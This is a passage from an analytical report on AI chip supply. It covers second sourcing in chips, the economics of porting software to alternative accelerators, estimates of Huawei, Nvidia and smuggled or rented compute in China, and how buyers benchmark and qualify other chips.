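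The evidence from actual military purchases is mixed. *The effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior* (1988), a Virginia Tech thesis, examined five subsystems of the Sidewinder missile that each had two suppliers. The original supplier cut its prices further after the second one arrived, and the newcomer's prices were competitive immediately. Five subsystems of one missile are a small sample, though. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* reports that splitting orders sometimes lowers expected total cost in a model that includes entry costs and learning. Two suppliers who expect to share the work may also collude. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* describes theory in which the incentive to collude is strong unless the suppliers are unsure of each other's costs, as they may be early in producing a sophisticated technology.

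In most of these cases both suppliers made the same product. AI buyers usually have to choose between different designs, so the closer military comparison is two weapons that do similar jobs. IDA, a US defence research institute, found very few formal competitions between such weapons in about 25 years. More often the competition was implicit, because the armed service could buy less of one system and more of the other if the first became too expensive.

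### IBM, Intel and AMD

The best-known case of second sourcing in computing began in 1981, when IBM chose Intel's 8088, a variant of the 8086 processor, for its first personal computer. According to *How Intel Got Big* (Halfhill, 2009), IBM told Intel to license the design to other manufacturers because chip factories often failed to deliver at the time. Intel was not yet powerful enough to refuse, and AMD, Fujitsu and Harris all became second sources.

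Intel and AMD signed a ten-year contract in February 1982. Each firm could make chips the other had designed if it paid a royalty, and it could earn further rights by offering its own designs. AMD had to abandon a partnership with the chip maker Zilog, so it wanted assurance that it would also get the successors to Intel's 8086.

This kind of contract made second sourcing fairly easy. The US District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Following "ICE" Module of Trial* (1994) that the original designer gave the other firm a magnetic tape of the detailed design, which the firm could use to prepare its factory. Without such help, the second source had to take the chip apart and work out how to reproduce its functions, which could take years. In either case, the second source's chip did not have to be identical to the original, as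 long as it did everything on the original's data sheet.

In mid-1984 Intel decided to be the only supplier of its next processor, the 386, and not to tell AMD or the public. This account comes from an arbitrator's findings, which the Supreme Court of California accepted as fact. Intel feared that it would sell fewer chips if customers knew. An Intel manager wrote in 1985 that the company did not need a second source, "especially since everyone assumes AMD will be one." The arbitrator ruled that Intel had broken its duty of good faith. *Advanced Micro Wins a Round in Fight With Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that AMD had also failed to deliver its side of the exchange adequately.

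By then Intel had less need of a partner. Its production had become more reliable, and it could make the same chip in duplicate factories. The summary of the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor sole source decision oral history panel* calls this practice "internal second sourcing". The 386 had also cost more than $100 million to design, twice as much as its predecessor, so Intel was less willing to share it. Other firms were now selling copies of IBM's computer, which gave Intel more customers and weakened IBM's bargaining position. Halfhill puts Intel's market share at 30% for the 8088, 65% for the 286 and 100% for the 386.

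AMD did not sell its own version of the 386 until March 1991, more than five years after Intel introduced the chip. The arbitrator blamed AMD for part of the delay because it could have started reverse-engineering the 386 in 1986. Halfhill estimates that AMD needed about 15 years to match Intel's designs.

Intel's fear of losing customers fits Farrell and Gallini's argument well, but the episode also shows how a commitment to competition can fail. AMD had no unconditional right to the 386, and by the time the chip appeared, customers had years of software written for Intel's designs. Intel therefore had much less to gain from a competitor than in 1982. It's hard to say how much Intel's later success owed to being the only supplier, since the 386 was also a much better chip than its predecessors.

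IBM could put AMD's 8088 in the same computer and run the same programs, but an AI developer that switches accelerators today has to port its software, which means adapting the code to a different design and checking that the results are still right.

| Kind of second source | What the supplier must do | What the buyer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed copy | Manufacture it | Test the part | AMD's 8086 and 286 |
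| Unlicensed copy | Work out the design, then manufacture it | Test the part | AMD's 386 and 486 |
| New design for the same programs | Design a compatible chip | Test it, and possibly change the circuit board | AMD's K6 |
| New design with its own software | Design the chip and its software stack | Port the software, then test it | Google's TPU, Huawei's Ascend |

In the PC industry, the supplier did most of the work needed for a second source, but with AI chips the buyer has to do a large part of it. Shared software standards could reduce the buyer's part.

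### A buyer's decision in numbers

Suppose a developer needs 100,000 chips, each of which will do work worth $70,000. The incumbent charges $40,000 a chip. Another supplier charges $50,000 for the same computing power, and porting the software would cost $100 million.

If supply is certain, the developer should not port. It gains $30,000 on each incumbent chip, or $3 billion in total, but would gain only $2 billion from the alternative, before the cost of porting. If it ported and still bought only incumbent chips, it would be $100 million worse off.

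Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the incumbent's supply is cut off completely before the chips arrive, in which case the developer pays nothing for them.

| | Supply continues (80%) | Supply is cut off (20%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without porting | $3.0 billion | $0 | $2.4 billion |
| With porting | $2.9 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.7 billion |

In general:

expected value of porting = p × N × (v − a) − K

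Here p is the probability of a cut-off, N the number of chips, v the value of each chip's work, a the price of the alternative and K the cost of porting. With these numbers, porting has an expected value of $400 million, or $300 million after subtracting K. It breaks even when the probability of a cut-off is 5%.

The alternative chips may cost more in a crisis, because all the incumbent's other customers will want them too. At $65,000 a chip, the expected benefit falls to $100 million, which barely covers the cost. If the other supplier is sold out, the port is worth nothing during the cut-off, so a developer may need to reserve chips as well as prepare its software.

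The calculation also leaves out the option of porting after the cut-off, which a developer would pay for only if the cut-off happened. Suppose each chip does its $70,000 of work evenly over four years before becoming obsolete on a fixed date. A year's delay would then cost $17,500 a chip, and waiting to port would have an expected value of only about $30 million. If porting took less than about three months, it would be better to wait. The case for porting early therefore depends heavily on how long the port takes.

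Unused software also goes out of date. The developer could keep the port working by always buying 10% of its chips from the alternative supplier. In a year without a cut-off, that adds $100 million to its spending, because each of those 10,000 chips costs $10,000 more. The expected gain from porting falls from $300 million to $220 million, so porting is still worthwhile.

As Farrell and Gallini's model would predict, porting also lowers the most a developer will pay for an incumbent chip. A developer with no alternative might pay up to $70,000, but one that has already ported will pay no more than $50,000. Porting costs $100 million, or $1,000 a chip for a developer that needs 100,000 chips, so even before porting, that developer will pay only about $51,000. For a developer that needs only 2,000 chips, porting adds $50,000 a chip. The alternative would then cost $100,000 a chip, more than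 the work is worth, so the possibility of porting gives this developer no bargaining power. Large developers are therefore much more likely than small ones to create a second source.

### When both suppliers fail together

A second source is useful only if it can deliver when the first one can't. Suppose each supplier has a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, there is a 16% chance that the first supplier fails while the second still works. Porting is then worth $320 million before subtracting the cost of porting, somewhat less than when the second supplier was certain to be available.

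Suppose instead that most of the risk comes from something the suppliers share, such as a foundry, with a 15% chance of stopping both. Each supplier also has an independent risk of about 5.9%, which keeps its total at 20%, so a buyer who assessed each supplier separately would see no difference. But the chance that both fail is now about 15.3%, compared with 4% if the failures were independent. The incumbent fails alone only 4.7% of the time, so porting is worth $94 million and no longer covers its cost.

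Suppliers of AI chips often depend on the same manufacturers. A buyer that uses chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google can negotiate better prices and is less exposed to a flaw in one design. But all three designers rely on TSMC and the same memory makers, so an accident at TSMC could stop all of the buyer's deliveries. By contrast, Intel's duplicate factories in the 1980s protected customers against a factory failure but did nothing about Intel's control of prices.

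A shortage at a foundry or memory maker could also last a long time. According to ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, an advanced chip factory costs $10–20 billion, and firms must commit the money years ahead.

Two suppliers can also depend on the same regulator. AMD gives a Chinese developer little protection against a US ban on Nvidia's chips, because the same performance limits apply to both. Huawei's Ascend protects much better against new US licensing decisions, but it depends on SMIC and on scarce memory. A buyer therefore has to start from the particular failure it is worried about, because the number of suppliers can be misleading.

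### Is computing power a strategic bottleneck?

An input is a strategic bottleneck if a buyer cannot make up for a shortage of it at reasonable cost within the relevant time. A scarce input is not a strategic bottleneck if the buyer has a workable substitute. There are several possible substitutes for more AI chips.

One option is to train for longer. At the same utilisation, half as many chips need twice as long, which may be acceptable for a modest shortage but not for a very large one. The 757 H100s that a foreign data centre may make available to Chinese companies without a licence would need about 65 years to do what 200,000 H100s can do in 90 days. Longer training runs also don't help with inference, because users want answers immediately.

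More efficient methods are a better substitute, but they mainly help a developer reach a fixed target. Suppose the computing needed for a given result halves every year. A developer with a quarter of its rival's chips could then match the rival's current model in two years. By then the rival, using the same methods on more chips, would probably have built a better model. A developer can keep up through efficiency alone only if it has methods that its rivals lack.

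Renting chips works well for a single developer that is short of them while others have spare capacity. But renting only moves existing chips from one user to another, so in a general shortage it mostly raises the price. The law now also limits renting by Chinese companies, probably even if they spread one large training run over several data centres.

Whether computing power is a strategic bottleneck therefore depends on who needs it and for what. An American developer can usually get more by paying more or waiting, unless something stops the whole industry's production. A Chinese developer that wants to reproduce an existing model within a few years has reasonable substitutes. If it wants to match the scale of the largest American training runs within a year, none of them is likely to be enough, and only a large supply of chips from outside US control would change that.

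## Estimates of chip supply: who has how much computing power

Huawei is the main supplier of AI chips that Chinese developers can buy without US government approval, but it does not publish full production figures. Chinese developers also use imported, smuggled and rented chips, and the records for these are worse. Analysts therefore have to infer China's total supply. Their estimates differ widely, but they agree that Huawei makes only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

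### How analysts count chips

One method is to estimate how many chips the factories can make. A foundry makes dies on silicon wafers 300 millimetres in diameter, each with room for about 143 dies of the size used in the Ascend 950. If 35% of the dies work, one wafer supplies 25 two-die chips, and if 50% work, it supplies 35. Outsiders rarely know this percentage, called the yield, so it is usually the largest source of error. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. The number of finished chips is much smaller, because each one also needs memory. Analysts can count memory in the same way, but must then guess how much of it each chip designer gets.

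Company accounts are more useful for Nvidia, which reports its revenue. Dividing revenue by an average price gives the number of chips, so $40 billion in revenue could come from a million chips at $40,000 each or 1.6 million at $25,000. The main source of error is the mix of products. Accounts can also contain possible signs of illegal trade. Epoch AI used unusually high monthly revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory to estimate how much HBM reached China illegally, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative, and the extra revenue could have ordinary causes.

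Comparing two countries' customs data can reveal shipments that only one of them recorded. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in known smuggling cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. The main weakness of this estimate is that "servers" covers many products besides AI servers. Two countries can also record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons, such as transit through a third port.

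Searches for chips by name find far fewer. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS, an American non-profit, found $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia GPUs in trade records from 2022 to 2025. In Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS found 56 chips, worth $1.7 million. One contract in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) was to supply a state-owned research institute with four A100s. These counts are minimums, since many buyers buy GPUs through large contracts that don't name the chip.

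Court cases give chip models, dates and amounts of money, but only for smugglers whom investigators caught. Some of the allegations may also be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

Satellite images can show how many chips a data centre has room for. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each building, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and converted that into electrical power, since nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Moving objects leave coloured ghosts in satellite images, and ghosts around the cooling fans helped to show that three of the buildings were in use.

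Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) then estimates how many chips are in the three working buildings. It assumes that about 76% of the racks are full, the reported rate for the area, which leaves 170 megawatts. It also assumes that each building contains the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. The result is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together worth 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The main source of error is uncertainty about what the racks contain. Because the method uses estimates of Huawei's sales, it can't independently confirm them.

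Horinger is probably among the largest AI data centres in China, but Cottier and Bye estimate that it has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, with the fourth building and another under construction.

### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. The table reconstructs the Huawei figure from Epoch's estimates for each chip model and adds the chips' combined memory bandwidth in H100-equivalents.

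| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth per chip | Total bandwidth, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 | 1.6 TB/s | 358,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 | 3.2 TB/s | 411,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 | 4.0 TB/s | 382,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | | 868,000 | | 1,151,000 |

Rounding probably explains the difference between the total of 868,000 and Epoch's 880,000. Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is worth 3.9 H100s, compared with 0.59 for Huawei's. The average Nvidia chip is therefore about 6.6 times as powerful, and Nvidia produces about 26 times as much computing power in total (3.9 × 6.6). Matching Nvidia's number of chips alone would bring Huawei to 15% of Nvidia's computing power, and matching the quality of its chips alone would bring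 Huawei to 25%.

The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode. Epoch's figures imply that the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 have the combined bandwidth of about 20 million H100s, roughly 18 times that of Huawei's. Nvidia's lead in the number of chips is the same as before, but its lead per chip falls to about 4.5-fold. These are datasheet figures, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes its disadvantage larger in practice.

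Other estimates put Huawei's share at a similar level or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed very high production of 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even at those volumes, Huawei's chips would provide only 5%, 4% and 2% as much computing power as Nvidia's in those years. The 2025 assumption was double the highest public estimate at the time, but Epoch's later estimate for that year is also 800,000. Analysts have evidently underestimated Huawei's production before, though by much less than the gap with Nvidia.

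The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates Huawei's 2026 production at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Feith cites this estimate in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a US think tank. Even the top of the range is less than half of Epoch's figure. The difference may come partly from which chips each estimate includes, since half of Huawei's chips this year do not use HBM.

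### Why memory limits Huawei

SMIC can probably make enough logic dies for many more Ascends, but Huawei can't get enough HBM to go with them. In late 2024, before US controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80% of them and used most of them in the next year or so, on about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs. It also assumes that 20% of the memory is wasted because the packaging fails:

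Huawei's share of the stockpile = 13 million × 16 GB × 80% ≈ 166 million GB

Memory already used = (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 122 million GB

Chips the remainder can supply = 45 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB ≈ 280,000

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile, what it had left would supply only 150,000 chips, and if it got 90%, about 410,000. Epoch adds 150,000 chips because HBM smuggled in 2025 would have saved some of the stockpile. This gives the 430,000 Ascend 910Cs in the table. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

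China's own HBM production is growing quickly from a very low level. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that this will rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI uses that estimate. But it takes about five months for a wafer to become part of a finished AI chip, so much of the increase comes too late for 2026 chip production. Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba, all want this memory. Epoch assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all the output of XMC, a smaller maker. This is enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, and smuggled HBM is enough for another 80,000.

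Even these numbers depend on Epoch's assumption that in 2026 Huawei will ship only the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT, not the 144-gigabyte one. The foreign stockpile can't supply the 950DT, because its memory stacks hold 16 gigabytes each and the chip needs four 24-gigabyte stacks.

The 950PR probably uses LPDDR, a cheaper kind of memory common in phones and laptops, so it avoids the shortage. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities, which lets Huawei produce far more 950PRs than 950DTs. In the table, 950PRs account for half of Huawei's chips and about 44% of its computing power, but only 31% of its memory bandwidth.

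### Scenarios for 2028

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it would make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. The estimate assumes that CXMT will be starting 100,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of that year and that Huawei will get 65% of the output. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei, and that Nvidia gets 44% of the world's HBM.

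| Scenario | Huawei's H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM only, 2028 | just under 1 million | about 1% |
| Ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM, 2028 | about 11 million | about 11% |
| Very large expansion of Chinese HBM, 2030 | 12–18 million | 12–18% |

The smuggling scenario is intended as an extreme case. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch considers that much smuggling implausible. The 2030 scenario assumes that Chinese factories start two million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. It also compares Huawei's 2030 output with Nvidia's output two years earlier, which overstates Huawei's relative position unless Nvidia stops growing.

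More memory alone would not let Huawei catch up with Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips do more computing per gigabyte. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM in 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips would do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, giving it nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 Nvidia would have only 11 times as much HBM, but its chips would do 9 times as much computing per gigabyte. It would still have about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei, and 32 times as much memory bandwidth.

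The 1% figure counts only chips made with Chinese HBM, so it is not a forecast of Huawei's total output. On the same basis, the figure for 2026 is about 0.5%, whereas Epoch's estimate from all sources is nearly 4%. Huawei's published plans contain no LPDDR chips for later years, but it could change them. If it made two million more chips like the 950PR in 2028, its output would roughly double, to about 2% of Nvidia's.

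The Nvidia estimate is also uncertain. Epoch assumes that Nvidia's main chip of 2028, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 gigabytes of memory. Early reports put it at a terabyte, which would mean the same supply of HBM was enough for only a quarter as many chips. More recent reports suggest as little as 192 gigabytes. Even at the extremes of its ranges, Epoch finds a more than 20-fold gap.

*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews, reports that Huawei's Ascend 960DT chip will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. An earlier launch would help Huawei get more computing power from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it has, but wouldn't increase its HBM supply.

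### Imports, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese developers have three other sources of computing power, each perhaps about as large as Huawei's 2026 production. The estimates below cover different periods and count different things, so they cannot simply be added together.

| Source | H100-equivalents | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production | 880,000 | Chips made in 2026 |
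| Licensed imports | up to about 900,000 | Chips approved from December 2025 to May 2026, if all were H200s |
| Smuggling | 290,000–1.6 million | Chips brought in through 2025 |
| Remote access | about 1–1.2 million | Chips in use in late 2026 |

Licensed imports are the least certain source. The US government approved exports of nearly 900,000 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but approved chips may not arrive, because the buyer may not order them, Nvidia may not have them, or Chinese customs may stop them. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) found in August that H200 deliveries remained "highly uncertain". If all the approved chips were H200s and arrived, they would provide slightly more computing power than Huawei's production for the year.

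Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that China legally bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US restricted them in April 2025. These chips provided only about 220,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, though that figure doesn't account for their high memory bandwidth.

Epoch's smuggling estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. It combines two calculations. One starts from public allegations that roughly 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, left legal supply chains. Two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors say that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though in the indictment they say only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company,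 had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing GPUs, roughly 50,000, may not be in China.

Epoch then estimated that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips. If 225,000 H100-equivalents were really smuggled in the alleged cases, the total would be about 280,000 at an 80% detection rate and 2.25 million at a 10% rate. The total therefore depends more on the detection rate than on the details of any one case.

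The other calculation uses the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in 2024, 38 to 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. The median result was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. This agreement is encouraging, but both ranges are so wide that they were likely to overlap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, close to Epoch's median of 169,000 for that year. But Epoch based its market calculation partly on the CNAS model, so the two estimates are not independent.

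Mint reports an October 2026 estimate from IFP that chips rented abroad provide 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips 22%. ServerNews gives IFP's total as 4.6 million H100-equivalents, of which about a million are rented. Smuggled chips would also make up about a million, which is plausible if smuggling continued in 2026 and Epoch's median for 2025 was about right. IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million rented. The forecast predates the US restrictions on renting in November, so the rented part may now grow much less or shrink.

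ChinaTalk estimates that China gets about a fifth of its computing power through remote access. It puts the rented chips at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about six million. IFP's figure for rented chips is similar, so the two estimates differ mainly on the total. In ChinaTalk's estimate, the rented share rises to a third among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, because Chinese companies rent chips in much larger groups than they can usually assemble from domestic ones.

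Both estimates could be missing rented chips. ChinaTalk finds that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, contain about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese customers rent in small amounts from large cloud companies elsewhere. King (2026) argues in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be raising China's computing power by more than 60%.

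Earlier attempts show how difficult the total is to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and cloud access, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing China's AI services need and got 2.8 million. The two figures are close, but reaching them involved a lot of guessing, and the supply estimate is meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

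The Chinese government's figures are exact but difficult to interpret. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports 1,590 exaFLOPS of AI computing power at the end of 2025 (an exaFLOPS is a million teraFLOPS). The Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports 2,592 exaFLOPS at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier. Neither article gives the numerical precision, and 2,592 exaFLOPS equals about 2.6 million H100s at 16-bit precision but only 1.3 million at 8-bit.

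The two official figures are also hard to reconcile. An increase of 146% implies about 1,050 exaFLOPS in September 2025. Computing power would then have grown by about 50% in the last three months of 2025, but by only 63% in the next nine months. The two figures probably don't count exactly the same equipment. Neither is directly comparable with IFP's 4.6 million, which includes chips abroad.

The US can hardly have 16 times China's computing power across all AI chips if China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, because the US would then need about 74 million. Epoch's smuggling report implies that the whole world had only about 22 million at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's 2026 production would bring that to 45 million. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but IFP's comparison, as ServerNews relays it, applies the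 16-fold figure to computing power for training.

### Market shares

Chinese chip makers sold 41% of the AI cards bought in China in 2025, according to market-share reports. TrendForce expects them to take nearly 90% of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Both figures can be right even if US-designed chips provide about 65% of China's computing power in 2027, as IFP expects, because market share and computing power are different measures.

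Market share measured by the number of cards counts a small, slow card the same as a large, fast one. Suppose buyers in China purchase 100 cards, of which 41 are domestic, and each domestic card costs $20,000 and has 0.6 times the computing power of an H100. The domestic share of revenue and of computing power then depends on which foreign cards make up the other 59.

| The other 59 cards | Domestic share of cards | Domestic share of revenue | Domestic share of computing power |
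|---|---|---|---|
| H20s at $12,000 | 41% | 54% | 74% |
| H200s at $25,000 | 41% | 36% | 29% |

The same 41% share of cards can therefore mean that domestic chips provide most of the new computing power or less than a third of it. In 2025, legal imports from Nvidia were mostly H20s until the US restricted them, so domestic chips probably made up a larger share of the legal market's computing power than of its cards. Including smuggled B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, would lower the domestic share of computing power considerably.

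The shares also cover different groups of chips. A market share counts sales within one year, while IFP counts all the chips that Chinese companies can use, including those they bought earlier, smuggled or rented abroad. If the US and Chinese governments together block nearly all H200 deliveries, domestic makers could have 90% of the 2026 market even though many Chinese developers still do most of their work on Nvidia chips.

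For a supplier such as Huawei, revenue share is probably the most useful measure, because revenue pays for the next generation of chips. A developer deciding whether it can train a large model needs to know how much computing power it can get in one place. The number of cards is not very useful to either the supplier or the developer.

### Shortages outside China and who owns the chips

American developers can buy better chips than Chinese developers can, but they can't always get as many as they want. Memory is in short supply worldwide. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, which leaves AMD, Google, Amazon and everyone else to share the rest. Even Nvidia is reducing the memory in its next flagship GPU because of high prices and limited supply. A buyer who switches to a smaller American chip designer may find that the designer has reserved less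 memory.

Advanced packaging also limits supply because chips keep getting larger. TSMC plans to increase its largest packages from 5.5 times the maximum size of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. The larger package needs about two and a half times as much interposer, so the same factory space would produce fewer of them. Each package would also contain more computing power, so the number of chips could fall without reducing the total supply of computing power.

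Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 will need nearly 12 gigawatts of electricity before cooling, if each needs two kilowatts including its share of the server and network. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) projects that US data centres will have a total capacity of 56 gigawatts at the end of the year. It puts China's at more than 24 gigawatts, although published estimates for China differ 15-fold. These totals include data centres for ordinary computing, so they are a poor guide to the number of AI chips. But they suggest that electricity limits China less than chip supply does, because China's power capacity is a little under half of the American level and its chip supply is much further behind.

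American companies also face logistical and political obstacles to building data centres at home, according to Mint. Some could rent the Malaysian capacity that Chinese tenants have to give up under the new US rule. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company whose major customer was ByteDance, wants at least 70% of its customers to be American companies by mid-2027.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI chips. Many other developers therefore depend on them for access. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing power from cloud companies. It was using roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, judging by a comparison in ChinaTalk. xAI had about 660,000 at the time, according to Epoch AI.

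Large cloud companies can reserve memory and factory capacity years ahead. A smaller developer usually has to choose from the chips these companies offer for rent, so it may use a TPU or a Trainium even if it would have preferred an Nvidia GPU.

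## Benchmarks and tests: how a buyer qualifies another chip

A developer that has to take whichever chip it can get still needs to know whether the chip will run its models correctly and at a reasonable cost. Buyers test in different ways, but it makes sense to run the cheaper tests first, so that an unsuitable chip fails before the buyer has spent much on it.

| Stage | What the buyer does | Failures it can catch |
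|---|---|---|
| Specifications | Compares number formats, memory, links and power | A model that doesn't fit, or a missing number format |
| Kernel tests | Times single operations, such as one matrix multiplication | Slow or missing kernels |
| Speed on one model | Runs a whole model on one server or a small group | Idle time between operations, weak serving software |
| Agreement of outputs | Compares results with those of a trusted chip | Compiler bugs, damage from shorter number formats |
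| Many chips | Repeats the job at full scale | Slow links, chips that hold up all the others |
| Long run | Runs the job for days or weeks and causes some failures on purpose | Hangs, memory faults, slow recovery |
| Live traffic | Sends the chip a small share of real requests | Rare faults, mistakes in configuration |

### Specifications and kernel tests

A buyer can rule out a chip in minutes by reading its datasheet. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no 8-bit floating-point (FP8) mode, so developers whose models use FP8, such as DeepSeek, must first convert them to 8-bit integers (INT8). Google's Ironwood TPU has no native 4-bit mode, which on Nvidia's newer chips increases speed but somewhat reduces quality.

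A datasheet is less useful for judging how well a particular model fits the chip. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) give an example in the SemiAnalysis article *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. Ironwood multiplies matrices on a grid of 256 by 256 cells and pads smaller matrices with zeros. The attention part of the model Llama 3 8B, which relates tokens to one another, works with vectors of 128 numbers, so at most half of the grid does useful work. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses vectors of 64, which lowers the limit to a quarter. Nvidia GPUs multiply in smaller blocks, so they lose almost no capacity to padding. A buyer therefore has to time each operation at the sizes its own model uses.

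Huawei's kernels do well in such tests, at least for DeepSeek's models. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow, reports INT8 matrix multiplications at 77–83% of the Ascend's peak. Huawei's attention kernel reached 65% of peak arithmetic, against 67% for DeepSeek's own kernel on an Nvidia H800. When memory was the limit, Huawei's kernel reached 84% of peak bandwidth and DeepSeek's reached 90%. These are shares of each chip's own peak, so they don't show which chip is faster, but they suggest that the kernels waste little of the hardware's capacity. A buyer with a less popular model may have to write its own kernels.

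A poor result may also improve quickly. Ibarra and colleagues describe a TPU kernel that fetched and processed data in blocks of the same size, which left little room to fetch the next block early. Making the processing blocks smaller increased decode speed on a small Qwen model by 49%.

### Speed on a whole model

Fast kernels don't guarantee a fast service, because the chip may still have to wait for the network or for the processor that schedules its work. Throughput also depends on how long users are willing to wait, since a chip that serves more users at once produces more tokens in total but answers each user more slowly. A quoted speed is therefore of little use without a latency target. In tests by Zuo and colleagues, one Ascend 910C produced 1,943 tokens per second with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token for each user, 974 with a limit of 30, and 538 with a limit of 15.

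Two public benchmarks cover several makes of chip. The first, MLPerf, is a suite of tests run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Vendors and their partners tune their own systems and submit the results for peer review. StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves MLPerf Inference v6.0 Gains* covers AMD's results from April 2026. The second is SemiAnalysis's InferenceX. Ibarra and colleagues published the first independent inference results for Ironwood on it in September 2026. The table also includes Huawei's own comparison with a published H100 result.

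| Source | Chips | Model and number format | Latency | Result | Who tuned the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StorageReview, on MLPerf | AMD MI355X, Nvidia B300 | Llama 2 70B; 4-bit on AMD | Up to 200 ms per token | AMD at 93% of Nvidia's speed | The vendors and their partners |
| StorageReview, on MLPerf | AMD MI355X, Nvidia B300 | Llama 2 70B; 4-bit on AMD | Up to 40 ms per token | AMD at 104% of Nvidia's speed | The vendors and their partners |
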